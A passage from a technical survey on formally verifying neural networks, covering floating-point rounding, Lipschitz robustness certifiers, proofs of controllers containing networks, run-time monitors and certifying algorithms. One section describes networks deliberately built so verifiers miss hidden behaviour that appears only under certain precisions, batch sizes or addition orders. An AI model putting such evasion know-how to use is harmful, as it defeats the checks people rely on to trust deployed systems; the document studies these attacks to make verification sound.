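In float32, one addition changes its result by a fraction of at most $u = 2^{-24}$, about 0.00000006. For a sum of $n$ numbers, the total error is at most about

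$$(n - 1)\, u\, \big(|x_1| + \dots + |x_n|\big),$$

whatever the order. With 1,000 numbers of size 10, that is about 0.6. If half of the numbers are negative, the sum itself may be close to zero, so a proved margin of 0.1 would guarantee nothing. Actual errors are usually far smaller because many of them cancel out, but the proof doesn't show that they will.

### Networks built to mislead a verifier

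An attacker who chooses the weights can cause harmful rounding errors deliberately. Szász and colleagues describe two attacks from 2021, both of which could lead a verifier to certify a false claim. Zombori and others built networks that exploited numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation software. Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in precision between the verifier and the deployed network. A proof checker with exact arithmetic would catch the errors that Zombori and others exploited, provided the verifier wrote a proof. It would not help if the proof is correct but the deployed network calculates differently.

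Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the exact result, and *practically sound* if they contain every result that the deployed network can produce. They showed that a theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound. For example, a verifier that computes the three-number sum in the order $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$ never has to round, so it reports exactly 1. This is correct for real numbers, but it misses the 0 that another order produces. A verifier can be practically sound by following the machine's order of addition if that order is known and fixed. Otherwise, it has to find the orders that give the most extreme results. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding these orders is NP-hard, and they proved that sorting the numbers by size is not enough.

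Szász and colleagues also built image classifiers that behave differently in different environments. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, running on a graphics processor, got 0.11% right when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten. They tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, which is part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. All eight missed the hidden behaviour in the first network and in a network that misbehaves only when numbers are added in a few rare orders. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should cover such orders, even though none of the test environments used them, because nobody can easily list the orders a complex environment might use.

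### Exact arithmetic in the checker

The most direct fix is to check with ratios of whole numbers, which need no rounding. Komendantskaya gives this as one reason for moving Marabou's proof checker to Imandra. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses the same approach for a different kind of certificate, which needs no proof tree.

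It relies on a *Lipschitz bound*, a number $L$ such that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes a given quantity by at most $L \cdot d$. Here the quantity is the *margin*, the gap between the highest score and another score. If the margin at $x$ is $m(x)$, and

$$m(x) > L\,\varepsilon$$

for every other label, then no input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ can get a different label. With $L = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, for example, a margin of 2 is enough because the margin can shrink by at most 1.5. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line distance over all the pixels together, so a distance of 0.3 could be a change of 0.3 in one pixel or of about 0.01 in each of 784.

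The certifier computes $L$ by multiplying the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. In the absolute-value network, the first layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x, -x)$, which stretches distances by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. ReLU never increases a distance, and adding the two units stretches it by at most another factor of $\sqrt{2}$. This gives $L = 2$, although the true value is 1. An $L$ that is too large only makes the certifier reject inputs it could have accepted. Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that for ordinarily trained networks the product is usually far too large to be useful, so the producer has to train the network to keep the product small.

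Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, and proved that it certifies an output only if the output is robust. An earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and others showed why such a proof was needed. For one network, it reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust, but Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified as robust. The program had calculated an $L$ that was too small. It also certified any output in which all the scores were equal, even though a tiny change can alter the label when scores are tied. Rounding could also make $L$ zero.

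The verified certifier took 17 minutes to compute its bounds for a network that classifies handwritten digits, then about 8 milliseconds for each output. It certified 95.74% of the test images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, 0.02 percentage points less than the unverified program. On CIFAR-10, it took 19 hours to compute the bounds and certified 46.12% of the images, while the network classified 57.7% correctly.

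The consumer still has to trust Dafny and a few facts of linear algebra that Tobler and colleagues assumed without proof. More importantly, their formal definition of robustness describes a network that calculates with real numbers. They acknowledge that an actual implementation will use floating point and leave that gap for later work.

### Adding the rounding error to the property

Because $L$ is usually too large, the certifier may have enough slack to absorb rounding. Murray (2026) tested this on the three networks from the earlier work in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. He found false certificates for all three, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in float32. At the distances people use in practice, he searched around every certified test image and found no counterexample.

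He then altered the weights in a way that greatly increased the rounding errors but hardly affected accuracy. The altered digit network classified 98.33% of images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The verified certifier accepted 9,549 of its outputs at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued. Rounding may be a minor concern at ordinary distances when the consumer trusts the producer, but it matters more without that trust.

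Simply using a larger $L$ would not help. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no multiple of the distance can cover it. The repair is to add a separate allowance. If rounding moves the margin by at most $\delta$ everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, then it is enough, in simplified form, to require

$$\hat m(x) > L\,\varepsilon + 2\delta,$$

where $\hat m(x)$ is the margin that the machine computed. One $\delta$ covers the error at $x$ and the other covers the error at the nearby input. In the example with $L\varepsilon = 1.5$, a computed margin of 1.6 would pass the old test but fail this one if $\delta$ were 0.1.

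Murray reports that the stricter test causes little loss on every network except the one for CIFAR-10, and that measuring that network's errors in higher precision before deployment recovers most of the loss. His certifier also rejects all the false certificates he had found.

This repair covers the deployed network, as long as the hardware rounds every operation as the theory assumes. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier he ran is an unverified Python program. Tobler and colleagues have a verified program, but it is for a different kind of arithmetic from the deployed network's. A consumer would want a verified program for the arithmetic the network uses, and there seems to be no obstacle in principle to combining the two pieces of work to get one.

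### A formal model of the arithmetic

Necula and Lee did not need an allowance for error in 1996, because their abstract machine added integers exactly as the Alpha processor did. A single floating-point addition is just as predictable, because the IEEE 754 standard specifies every bit of the result. So one can also define the network in the processor's arithmetic and prove properties of that definition.

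*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) stores a network in Lean as a graph of basic operations, such as matrix multiplication and ReLU. It can evaluate the same graph with real numbers for proofs, with ranges for bounds, or with a bit-by-bit model of float32 that includes infinities and the other special values. Using the same graph prevents the common mistake of verifying one version of a network and running another.

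George and colleagues distinguish carefully between what they have proved, what a program merely checks, and what they assume:

| Status | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Proved in Lean | Translating a limited class of programs into graphs preserves their meaning; the bit-by-bit model of float32 agrees with a simpler "calculate exactly, then round" model when all values are finite; the rules for computing ranges are correct for some operations |
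| Checked by a program written in Lean | The structure of a particular certificate and the bounds it contains |
| Outside the proofs | Code for graphics processors, external solvers, Lean's own fast floating-point numbers, and the claim that real hardware matches the float32 model |

A check run in Lean can be much weaker than a Lean proof. In a test with 30 robustness questions about digit classifiers, TorchLean's own methods settled at most 6, while an external solver running on a GPU settled 13. George and colleagues count the solver's answers only after the Lean program has replayed them. But the replay uses Lean's fast floating-point numbers, which Lean's proof-checking core cannot reason about, so for these answers the consumer must also trust Lean's compiler and the processor's arithmetic.

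The exact, bit-by-bit float32 model would avoid that, but it is extremely slow. One stage in the design of a small neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, the usual software for neural networks, and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with this model. TorchLean was about 80,000 times slower, although some of the gap may come from other differences between the two programs.

Large networks need graphics processors, which the formal model does not cover. TorchLean can call GPU *kernels*, small programs that run on the graphics processor. These include Nvidia's library for matrix multiplication and fast code for attention, the central operation in a transformer. For each kernel, George and colleagues state what the result should be and under which conditions, including the rounding mode and the order of additions. Where they only test that the code meets this description, they record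 the agreement as an assumption. Some GPU code adds numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so the exact bits of the result may vary too. An error bound that holds for every order then seems more useful than an exact model.

### Compilers, quantisation and new weights

A certificate can also become invalid after it has been checked. Developers usually write a network in PyTorch, export it to a standard file format for the verifier, and compile it for the chip that will run it. George and colleagues list several things that can go wrong in these steps. Some export tools record only the operations from one trial run and miss branches that the run didn't take. The meaning of an operation can depend on the version of the file format. The exported network may also pad the edges of an image differently, so that it computes a different function even though it accepts the same inputs and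 gives plausible answers.

A network verifier that reads the exported file doesn't examine the code that will run, so the exporter and the compiler are both part of the trusted computing base. An error bound that holds for every order of addition still applies if the compiler only reorders additions, but the proof no longer applies if the compiler changes the function.

*Quantisation* stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. This changes the network before any rounding happens during the calculation. For example, $y = 0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ provably stays below 0.95 when $x$ is between $-1$ and $1$. If the chip can store weights only in steps of 0.25, each 0.9 becomes 1 and $y$ can reach 1. The 0.95 bound is then false, even if the chip's arithmetic is exact.

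A less precise number format increases rounding error, even when the weights stay the same. When Murray ran his networks in float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, the distances at which he found false certificates rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009, thousands of times larger than in float32.

The producer should therefore quantise the network before proving its properties. This order can also make the proof easier to trust, because whole numbers add up to the same result in any order, as they did on the Alpha, and the chip rounds only when it rescales the results. Szász and colleagues mention such fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route to practically sound verification, because its rounding error has a known limit.

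Retraining replaces the weights, so the retrained network needs a new certificate too. Marabou's checker compares the proof with the network in the verification query, so it would detect the change, but only if someone reran it after the update. For a Lipschitz certifier, the producer has to recompute $L$. Tobler and colleagues' program takes 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, which would be too slow for a network that changes every day. Murray found a way to do the same calculation in double precision while tracking the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster.

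The old proof may still be useful after a small update. If the new weights change the output by at most $\eta$ anywhere in the region, a proved margin of $m$ is still at least $m - \eta$. Changing one output weight of the absolute-value network from 1 to 1.01 raises $y$ by at most 0.01 when $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so $y$ is still below 1.5. In a deep network, a change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later layers, and finding a useful $\eta$ may take as much work as a new proof.

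## Proving a system that contains a network

A proof about the braking network helps the car's passengers only if someone also proves that a car whose network has the proven property doesn't crash. Komendantskaya calls a program that comes with both proofs *proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code*, where "symbolic" refers to ordinary handwritten code.

In her notation $s(u \circ f \circ e)$, $e$ and $u$ convert the network's inputs and outputs, and the surrounding program $s$ now includes a model of how the car moves. The network property $\Xi$ concerns only $f$ and its vectors. A *solution property* $\Phi$ concerns $u \circ f \circ e$, so it can refer to metres and seconds, and the program property $\Psi$ concerns the whole system. Three lemmas connect them:

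| Lemma | Statement |
|---|---|
| Network lemma | $\Xi(f)$ |
| Embedding lemma | For every $g$: $\Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e)$ |
| Program lemma | For every $h$: $\Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h))$ |

Together, the program lemma and the network lemma give $\Psi(s(u \circ f \circ e))$. Because of the words "for every", whoever proves the program lemma doesn't need to know anything about neural networks, and after retraining the producer has to redo only the network lemma.

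### Two cars

Komendantskaya's example is a car that follows another one, which drives at constant speed. Let $p$ be the gap between them and $v$ the closing speed, and suppose the rear car can brake at $B = 5$ m/s². From a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking takes 2 seconds, and the gap shrinks by

$$\frac{v^2}{2B} = \frac{100}{10} = 10 \text{ metres}.$$

Any gap above 10 metres is therefore enough. A gap of 12 metres shrinks to 2.

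The general proof is hardly longer. After $t$ seconds of braking at $B$, the gap is $p - vt + Bt^2/2$. It is smallest at $t = v/B$, where it equals $p - v^2/2B$. So if the controller brakes at $B$ or harder whenever $p > v^2/2B$, a car that starts with such a gap never hits the one in front. This implication is the program lemma, and the rule about when to brake is the solution property.

The network itself works with scaled numbers between $-1$ and $1$. Suppose $e$ maps gaps of 0 to 100 metres and closing speeds of 0 to 20 m/s onto that range, and $u$ multiplies the output by 10 to get an acceleration. The network then has to satisfy

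$$5(x_1 + 1) > (x_2 + 1)^2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1, x_2) \le -0.5.$$

For a distance of 12 metres and a speed of 10 m/s, the inputs are $-0.76$ and $0$. The left side of the condition is 1.2 and the right side is 1, so the network must output $-0.5$ or less, which means braking at 5 m/s² or harder. The embedding lemma is the algebra that turns one version of the rule into the other.

This contract is useless for driving because it requires hard braking wherever the gap is *safe*. A car 90 metres behind and closing at 1 m/s has to brake at full strength and keep braking as the gap grows. Komendantskaya says in a footnote that the example is a toy, in which the network learns to imitate a controller that always brakes.

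A usable contract is weaker and lets the network do anything that leaves enough room to brake later. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a contract of this kind. Their controller makes a new decision at least every $T$ seconds. It may always brake at $B$, and it may choose another acceleration $a$ if the gap after $T$ seconds would still exceed the braking distance:

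$$p - vT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 > \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2B}.$$

(A further condition excludes choices that let the gap close completely and reopen within the $T$ seconds.) With $T = 0.1$, a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the options look like this:

| Choice | Gap after 0.1 s | Braking distance by then | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 11.025 m | 9.025 m | Yes |
| Keep the same speed | 11 m | 10 m | Yes |
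| Speed up at 1 m/s² | 10.995 m | 10.201 m | Yes |
| Speed up at 5 m/s² | 10.975 m | 11.025 m | No |

Every permitted choice leaves the car with enough room to brake, and the next decision starts from that condition. The argument therefore applies to every decision, so the proof holds for a trip of any length.

### One specification for several provers

No single tool is good at all three lemmas, as Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues explain in *Vehicle* (2024). Interactive theorem provers, in which a person guides the proof, suit the program lemma, but at the time nobody had verified a network of more than a few hundred neurons entirely inside one. Network verifiers handle much larger networks but can't reason about a car that drives for an hour. The embedding lemma suits neither kind of tool, because it mixes arbitrary conversion code with properties of long, unreadable vectors. *Vehicle* calls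 the lack of a practical way to prove this lemma the *embedding gap*. More broadly, the term means the difference between a property of the network's input vectors and a property of the real things those vectors represent.

People usually write the specification three times, for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, and then judge by eye that all three versions mean the same thing. Vehicle is a language that lets them write it once, in real units. Its compiler translates the specification into a loss function for training, into queries for the verifier Marabou, and into a statement for the theorem prover Agda.

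Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it on a car in a crosswind. The road is 6 metres wide, the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. At each step a small network receives the current sensor reading $x$ and the previous one $y$, both measured from the centre of the road, and outputs a change $c$ in sideways velocity. The solution property is

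$$|x| \le 3.25 \;\land\; |y| \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; |c + 2x - y| < 1.25.$$

The odd-looking expression makes sense on a closer look. If the car drifted as far in the next step as in the last one, it would end up at $x + (x - y) = 2x - y$, and the network has to cancel most of that. The true next position can differ from $c + 2x - y$ by 0.5 because of the error in $x$, which counts twice, by 0.25 because of the error in $y$, and by 1 because of the wind. Since

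$$1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3,$$

the car stays within 3 metres of the centre, which is exactly half the road. Its next sensor reading is then within 3.25, so the argument applies again. Daggitt and colleagues carry out this induction in Agda.

Marabou gets a version in the network's own units. Vehicle rescales readings between $-4$ and $4$ to numbers between 0 and 1, so 3.25 becomes 0.90625 and the requirement on the output turns into

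$$2.75 < c + 16x' - 8y' < 5.25,$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are the scaled readings. A road engineer could check the original but would struggle with this one. The user never sees it.

Agda treats the network as an unknown function and relies on Vehicle to check whether the property holds, so Agda itself never checks a proof of the network lemma. Vehicle looks up Marabou's stored answer and compares hashes of the network file to confirm that nobody has changed the network since. Retraining the network makes the Agda proof fail, as it should. But the consumer has to trust both Marabou and Vehicle's translation into Agda, the one translation that Daggitt and colleagues have not proved correct. They are exploring whether certificates like the ones that Desmartin and colleagues' checker reads could replace the stored answer. Vehicle also treats the network's numbers as real numbers, so the rounding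 problem remains.

Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first modular proof of a complete program of this kind to use both an automatic and an interactive prover. They also call the scenario a toy. It avoids a difficulty found even in the two-car example, the square of the closing speed. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so Vehicle would reject the two-car contract with an error.

### Curved boundaries and unlimited time

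Teuber and colleagues start from *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for programs that mix discrete decisions with differential equations. A formula in this logic can express that the gap stays positive whatever the controller chooses and however often the loop runs. They prove in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that a *control envelope* is safe, or take such a proof from the existing literature. An envelope is a rule that gives all the permitted actions in each state, like the inequality for the two cars.

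The method of Teuber and colleagues derives from the envelope a requirement that the network's action be permitted in every state the safety proof covers. If a verifier proves that the network meets this requirement, their theorem transfers the safety guarantee to the system that contains the network. The theorem assumes that the verifier is sound, so the consumer has to trust their tool N³V and the solvers it calls.

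N³V encloses the curves between straight line segments, which a linear verifier can process. This can produce false alarms near the curve. But each alarm comes with a region of inputs on which each ReLU is either always active or always inactive, so the network is a single linear function there. An exact solver can then decide whether the region contains a real counterexample, using only as many variables as the network has inputs.

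For cruise control, Teuber and colleagues trained networks with two and four layers of 64 ReLUs. Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger network was unsafe on about 3% of its inputs, and some of those led to crashes in simulation. After two more rounds of training focused on the unsafe regions, N³V proved the network safe everywhere except at very small gaps, below 0.08 on a scale up to 100, which an emergency brake can handle.

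They also tried four tools that simulate the whole loop of network and car for a limited time. The only one that succeeded needed 711 seconds to show that 0.009% of the state space was safe for a tenth of a second. N³V needed 124 seconds to prove safety for the whole range and unlimited time. The comparison somewhat favours N³V, because it starts from a finished proof about the car's motion, while the other tools have to analyse that motion themselves. Still, this advantage is a good reason to reuse such proofs where they exist.

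The hardest case was a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend, with 270 ReLUs per network. Teuber and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft flies level, and they excluded "clear of conflict" advice. Under these assumptions, they proved the network safe when the previous advice was "do not climb" (0.35 hours) or "do not descend" (0.28 hours). It was unsafe after each of the six other kinds of advice. Listing all the unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours for each kind and found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. In one region, the network tells the pilot to climb and then reverses to a steep descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, there were counterexamples even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

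The last example is a Zeppelin that has to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. The trained network flew it for 30,000 time steps without a crash. A 4.1-hour analysis then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Training and the test flights both used uniformly random gusts, which hardly ever form the dangerous sequences.

### When a camera measures the gap

All these proofs start from quantities, such as a gap in metres, that are exact or have a known error bound. Suppose instead that a second network estimates the gap from a camera image. The function $e$ then includes the effects of the lens, the light, the rain on the road and the paint on the car in front. A reasonable contract for this network would be "if the true gap is 12 metres, the estimate is between 11.5 and 12.5", but the true gap doesn't appear among the pixels. Proving the embedding lemma would require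 a formula for which images a 12-metre gap can produce, and nobody has one.

The standard example is TaxiNet, a network that Boeing uses in an experimental system for steering aircraft on the ground. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle from an onboard camera image. Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing formula.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to simulate the camera. This generator produces an image from the aircraft's position and heading and two free numbers, which represent variation such as which part of the dashed centre line is in view. Feeding the image into the steering network gives one combined network with four inputs. A verifier can handle this combined network, and the property can again refer to position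 in metres and heading in degrees.

They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed the range of steering angles for each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway, heading within 10 degrees of straight, gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

Katz and colleagues greatly simplified the problem to make the proof feasible. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original images were 200 × 360 pixels in colour, but the verified system takes 8 × 16 greyscale images. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two free inputs after noticing that the generator often produced strange artefacts near the ends of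 that range.

The guarantee covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that it is unlikely to reproduce its training pictures exactly, so the proof may not cover any real pictures. They measured how far each training picture is from the nearest generated one, which is useful for comparing generators but doesn't extend the proof to real pictures. Proving robustness around every generated picture might do so if the distances were small enough, and Katz and colleagues mention combining the two kinds of proof as future work.

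The method has improved a lot since then. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied it to a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle, with 32 × 32 pixel images from a driving simulator. On the greyscale version, an earlier verifier had left 3,868 of 10,000 cells undecided. Their procedure decided all of them. It proved 6,536 safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464, at a cost of 1,043 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor. (Some of those failures may be starts that are too fast and too close for any controller.)

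For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues built a better generator whose free inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions instead of a range of numbers with no physical meaning. The verification has so far decided over 80% of the cells in 550 hours, and nearly all the others have yet to be analysed. To get that far, they had to replace the network that reads the images with one that is easier to verify. In a separate test limited to about 10 hours, the replacement yielded 120 proved cells, compared with 10 for the original, but its average error in judging distance was 0.38 metres instead of 0.17. They state that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera it replaces, and that all their images are simulated.

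### Replacing the camera with probabilities

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, gave up on modelling pictures. They ran TaxiNet, at full resolution, on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted its mistakes. These are the counts for the heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
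| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Păsăreanu and colleagues replace an aircraft's camera and network with percentages for how often the network detects the aircraft's heading. When the aircraft is heading right, for example, the network detects this in 1,017 of 1,972 cases, or 51.6%. A standard tool then uses these percentages to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. For 30 time steps, the computation takes less than a tenth of a second, regardless of the network's size.

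The result is a probability that depends on assumptions nobody can check by looking at the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples of what the camera will see in service, and that the distribution of those images doesn't change over time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, so a table of its mistakes on sunny mornings would be a poor guide to its mistakes in the evening.

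In the model, mistakes at different steps are also independent, whereas real mistakes probably come in runs. Suppose a network misreads one image in ten and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after three misreadings in a row. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of misreading any three given images is one in a thousand. If low sun causes the mistakes and affects all three images together, the chance is closer to one in ten.

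Sampling error is a smaller worry, and a tool can account for it by computing a confidence interval from the counts. But in this study, that calculation covered no more than four time steps in two hours.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) works out how good perception needs to be. It first checks that the taxiing system is safe if the network, TaxiNet, is always right. A program then computes the *weakest assumption*, the least demanding condition on perception under which the system is still safe. In effect, the program finds the solution property by itself. This does not establish whether TaxiNet meets the condition, so the paper proposes monitoring the network's outputs while the aircraft is moving.

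### Proving the wrapper

Run-time checking is also a legitimate option in proof-carrying code. Necula and Lee wrote in 1996 that a producer may insert extra run-time checks to make a proof simpler, although this slows the code somewhat. They had not needed to do so themselves, but the trade-off is much more attractive for networks.

A *run-time monitor*, also called a shield, is code that checks a learned component's output and replaces it when it breaks a rule. Let $k(p, v)$ be the acceleration that the network proposes for the two-car example. The car then uses

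$$h(p, v) = \begin{cases} k(p, v) & \text{if the contract allows it,} \\ -B & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At 12 metres and 10 m/s, a proposal to keep the same speed passes, and a proposal to speed up at 5 m/s² makes the car brake instead. The function $h$ satisfies the solution property for every possible $k$, including a network with random weights, so the network and embedding lemmas are no longer necessary. The producer still has to prove the program lemma and a few lines of ordinary code, which proof-carrying code has always handled well. The producer can retrain the network every night, and the network's size and rounding errors don't affect the proof.

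The ModelPlex tool can automatically derive the test in the middle from a proof in differential dynamic logic. Teuber and colleagues use the same formula but prove in advance that the network always passes it. The two approaches combine well. For the cruise controller that Teuber's group retrained, the proof covers nearly every state, and a fallback is needed only at very small gaps.

The monitor guarantees that the car never takes an action outside the contract, but it doesn't make the network good at driving. If the network always proposes forbidden actions, the car will only brake.

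The system needs an action that is known to be safe. For a car following another car, that action is braking, as long as the brakes work as the proof assumes. On ice, the braking deceleration $B$ might be 2 m/s² instead of 5. Stopping from 10 m/s then takes 25 metres, and a car that starts to brake at 12 metres hits the other one at about 7 m/s, even though the monitor works correctly and the proof is valid. The contract also doesn't cover traffic behind the car. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre that needs its own proof.

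The monitor also needs reliable measurements. If the camera network reports 12 metres when the true gap is 9, the monitor lets the car keep its speed even though the car can no longer stop in time. So the monitor should get the gap from a different sensor, such as radar, with a known limit on its error. If that limit is 1 metre, the monitor must treat a reading of 12 metres as 11. Keeping the same speed for 0.1 seconds would then leave 10 metres, which is no more than the braking distance, so the car has to brake now. Less precise sensors make the monitor intervene earlier.

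The fallback may also reduce performance by being much harsher than necessary, since a proposal that slightly violates the limit triggers full braking.

For perception, there may be no better sensor to compare with. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore built a guard that checks TaxiNet for patterns of neuron activity that tend to go with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts. If fog causes one image to fail, the next few will probably fail too. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. TaxiNet got the heading right on 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images, and the position right on 66%, compared with 62%. The computed probability of leaving the taxiway also fell. However, the guard only makes mistakes rarer, whereas the braking monitor excludes forbidden actions altogether.

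### When a network proposes the certificate

Both the monitor and Teuber and colleagues' method require someone to know in advance which states are safe. School physics is enough to work this out for two cars, but there may be no known formula for a drone with a swinging load or a robot with many joints.

What one would like to have is a *barrier function*, a function $w$ of the system's state with three properties:

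- $w$ is negative in every state in which the system may start.
- $w$ is zero or positive in every unsafe state.
- From a state where $w$ is negative, the system can move only to states where $w$ is still negative.

A system with such a function never becomes unsafe. For the two cars, $w = v^2/2B - p$ works because it is negative exactly when the gap exceeds the braking distance. With a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, $w$ is $-2$. While the car brakes at $B$, the gap and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so $w$ stays at $-2$ until the closing speed is zero and 2 metres are left.

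If nobody can find a suitable $w$ by hand, one can train a network to be $w$, penalizing it for every sampled state where it breaks one of the conditions. A related function, the *Lyapunov function*, shows that a system reaches a target, such as the centre of the runway. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system moves.

The consumer doesn't need to know how the producer found $w$, because a bad $w$ fails the check. But this check is much harder than dividing by 641, because the conditions have to hold in every state, and the third involves the network $w$, the controller and the equations of motion all at once. A learned barrier function is therefore a certificate that needs a verifier to show that it meets the conditions, and preferably a second certificate to prove that it does.

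In 2024, proofs about systems that contain a network had not got very far. Teuber and colleagues report that the only verified examples for continuous-time systems had controllers with a single linear layer, and that some researchers who trained such functions had skipped verification. Comparable work on unlimited time had handled networks of at most about 30 neurons.

Isac and colleagues' 2025 tests of proof minimisation included safety certificates for controllers, and Marabou's proofs about them took only a few seconds to check. So for small systems, a producer can already send a controller, a learned function that shows why it is safe, and a proof that the function does what it should. The proof assumes the equations of motion, so the consumer still has to decide whether they describe the real machine.

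## Certificates for individual outputs

A consumer can use a learned barrier function without trusting the network that proposed it, because a verifier checks the function first. The same approach works for a network's individual answers. The consumer treats the network as an untrusted producer, requires evidence with each answer, and rejects any answer whose evidence fails the check. Nobody has to prove anything about the weights or their rounding errors. The consumer still needs a specification, but it only has to define what counts as a correct answer to the question asked.

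### A colouring or an odd cycle

Certificates for individual outputs were in use before they were applied to neural networks. A *certifying algorithm*, as described in *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), takes an input $x$ and returns a *witness* $w$ along with the output $y$. A simple checker then uses $x$, $y$ and $w$ to confirm that $y$ is correct.

Suppose a manager wants to split the staff into two shifts, and some pairs of people refuse to work together. We can represent this as a graph with a point for each person and a line between each such pair. The split is possible exactly when the graph is *bipartite*, meaning we can colour every point red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no, and the manager can't tell from that answer alone whether it is right.

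If the answer is yes, a certifying program also returns the colouring, and the checker confirms that the two ends of every line have different colours. If the answer is no, the program returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines, such as Ana–Ben–Cleo–Ana. If Ana is red, Ben has to be green and Cleo red, so Ana would also have to be green. The checker confirms that the lines exist, form a loop, and are odd in number.

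Finding the loop takes little extra work. The program colours one point red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red and so on, and records which neighbour gave each point its colour. If a line has the same colour at both ends, the program traces both ends back to where their paths meet. The two paths and the line together form an odd loop. The manager doesn't need to know the theorem that every graph without a valid colouring contains such a loop. Like the harder half of the Farkas lemma, that theorem matters only to the producer, because it guarantees that a witness exists.

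The developers of LEDA, a popular library of algorithms, learned the value of witnesses from a bug. In 1991 they added a program that tests whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines. Two years later, a researcher sent them a graph that the program had reported as impossible to draw this way, together with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The algorithm was known to be correct, but the program contained a mistake that took days to find. The developers then changed the program to give evidence for a "no" answer as well, by showing one of two patterns in the graph that can't be drawn without crossings.

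McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. Some are no slower than their non-certifying versions, but certifying the drawing test makes it two to ten times slower. Alkassar et al. (2011) developed a method for formally proving that an individual output is correct.

A witness may prove less than it seems to. Binary search looks up a number in a sorted list, and its witness for "7 is not in the list" is a pair of neighbours with 7 between them, such as 5 and 9. In the unsorted list 7, 5, 9, the same witness passes the check although the list contains 7. The witness therefore proves only that either the list is unsorted or 7 is missing. Checking that the list is sorted would take longer than the search, so the consumer usually has to know from another source that it is sorted.

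### Training a network to prove its answers

LEDA's programmers wrote code that computes the witness, but a network has to learn to produce one. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) tried training networks to do this for the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

For 212 and 159 the answer is 53, and the witness is the pair $1$ and $-1$, because

$$1 \cdot 212 + (-1) \cdot 159 = 53.$$

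The checker confirms this equation and that 53 divides both numbers. These checks are enough because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides the left side, and therefore divides 53, so no common divisor is larger than 53. If the network answered 51, the checker would reject it with any witness, because 51 does not divide 212. It would also reject 1, which does divide both numbers, because any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53 and so cannot equal 1.

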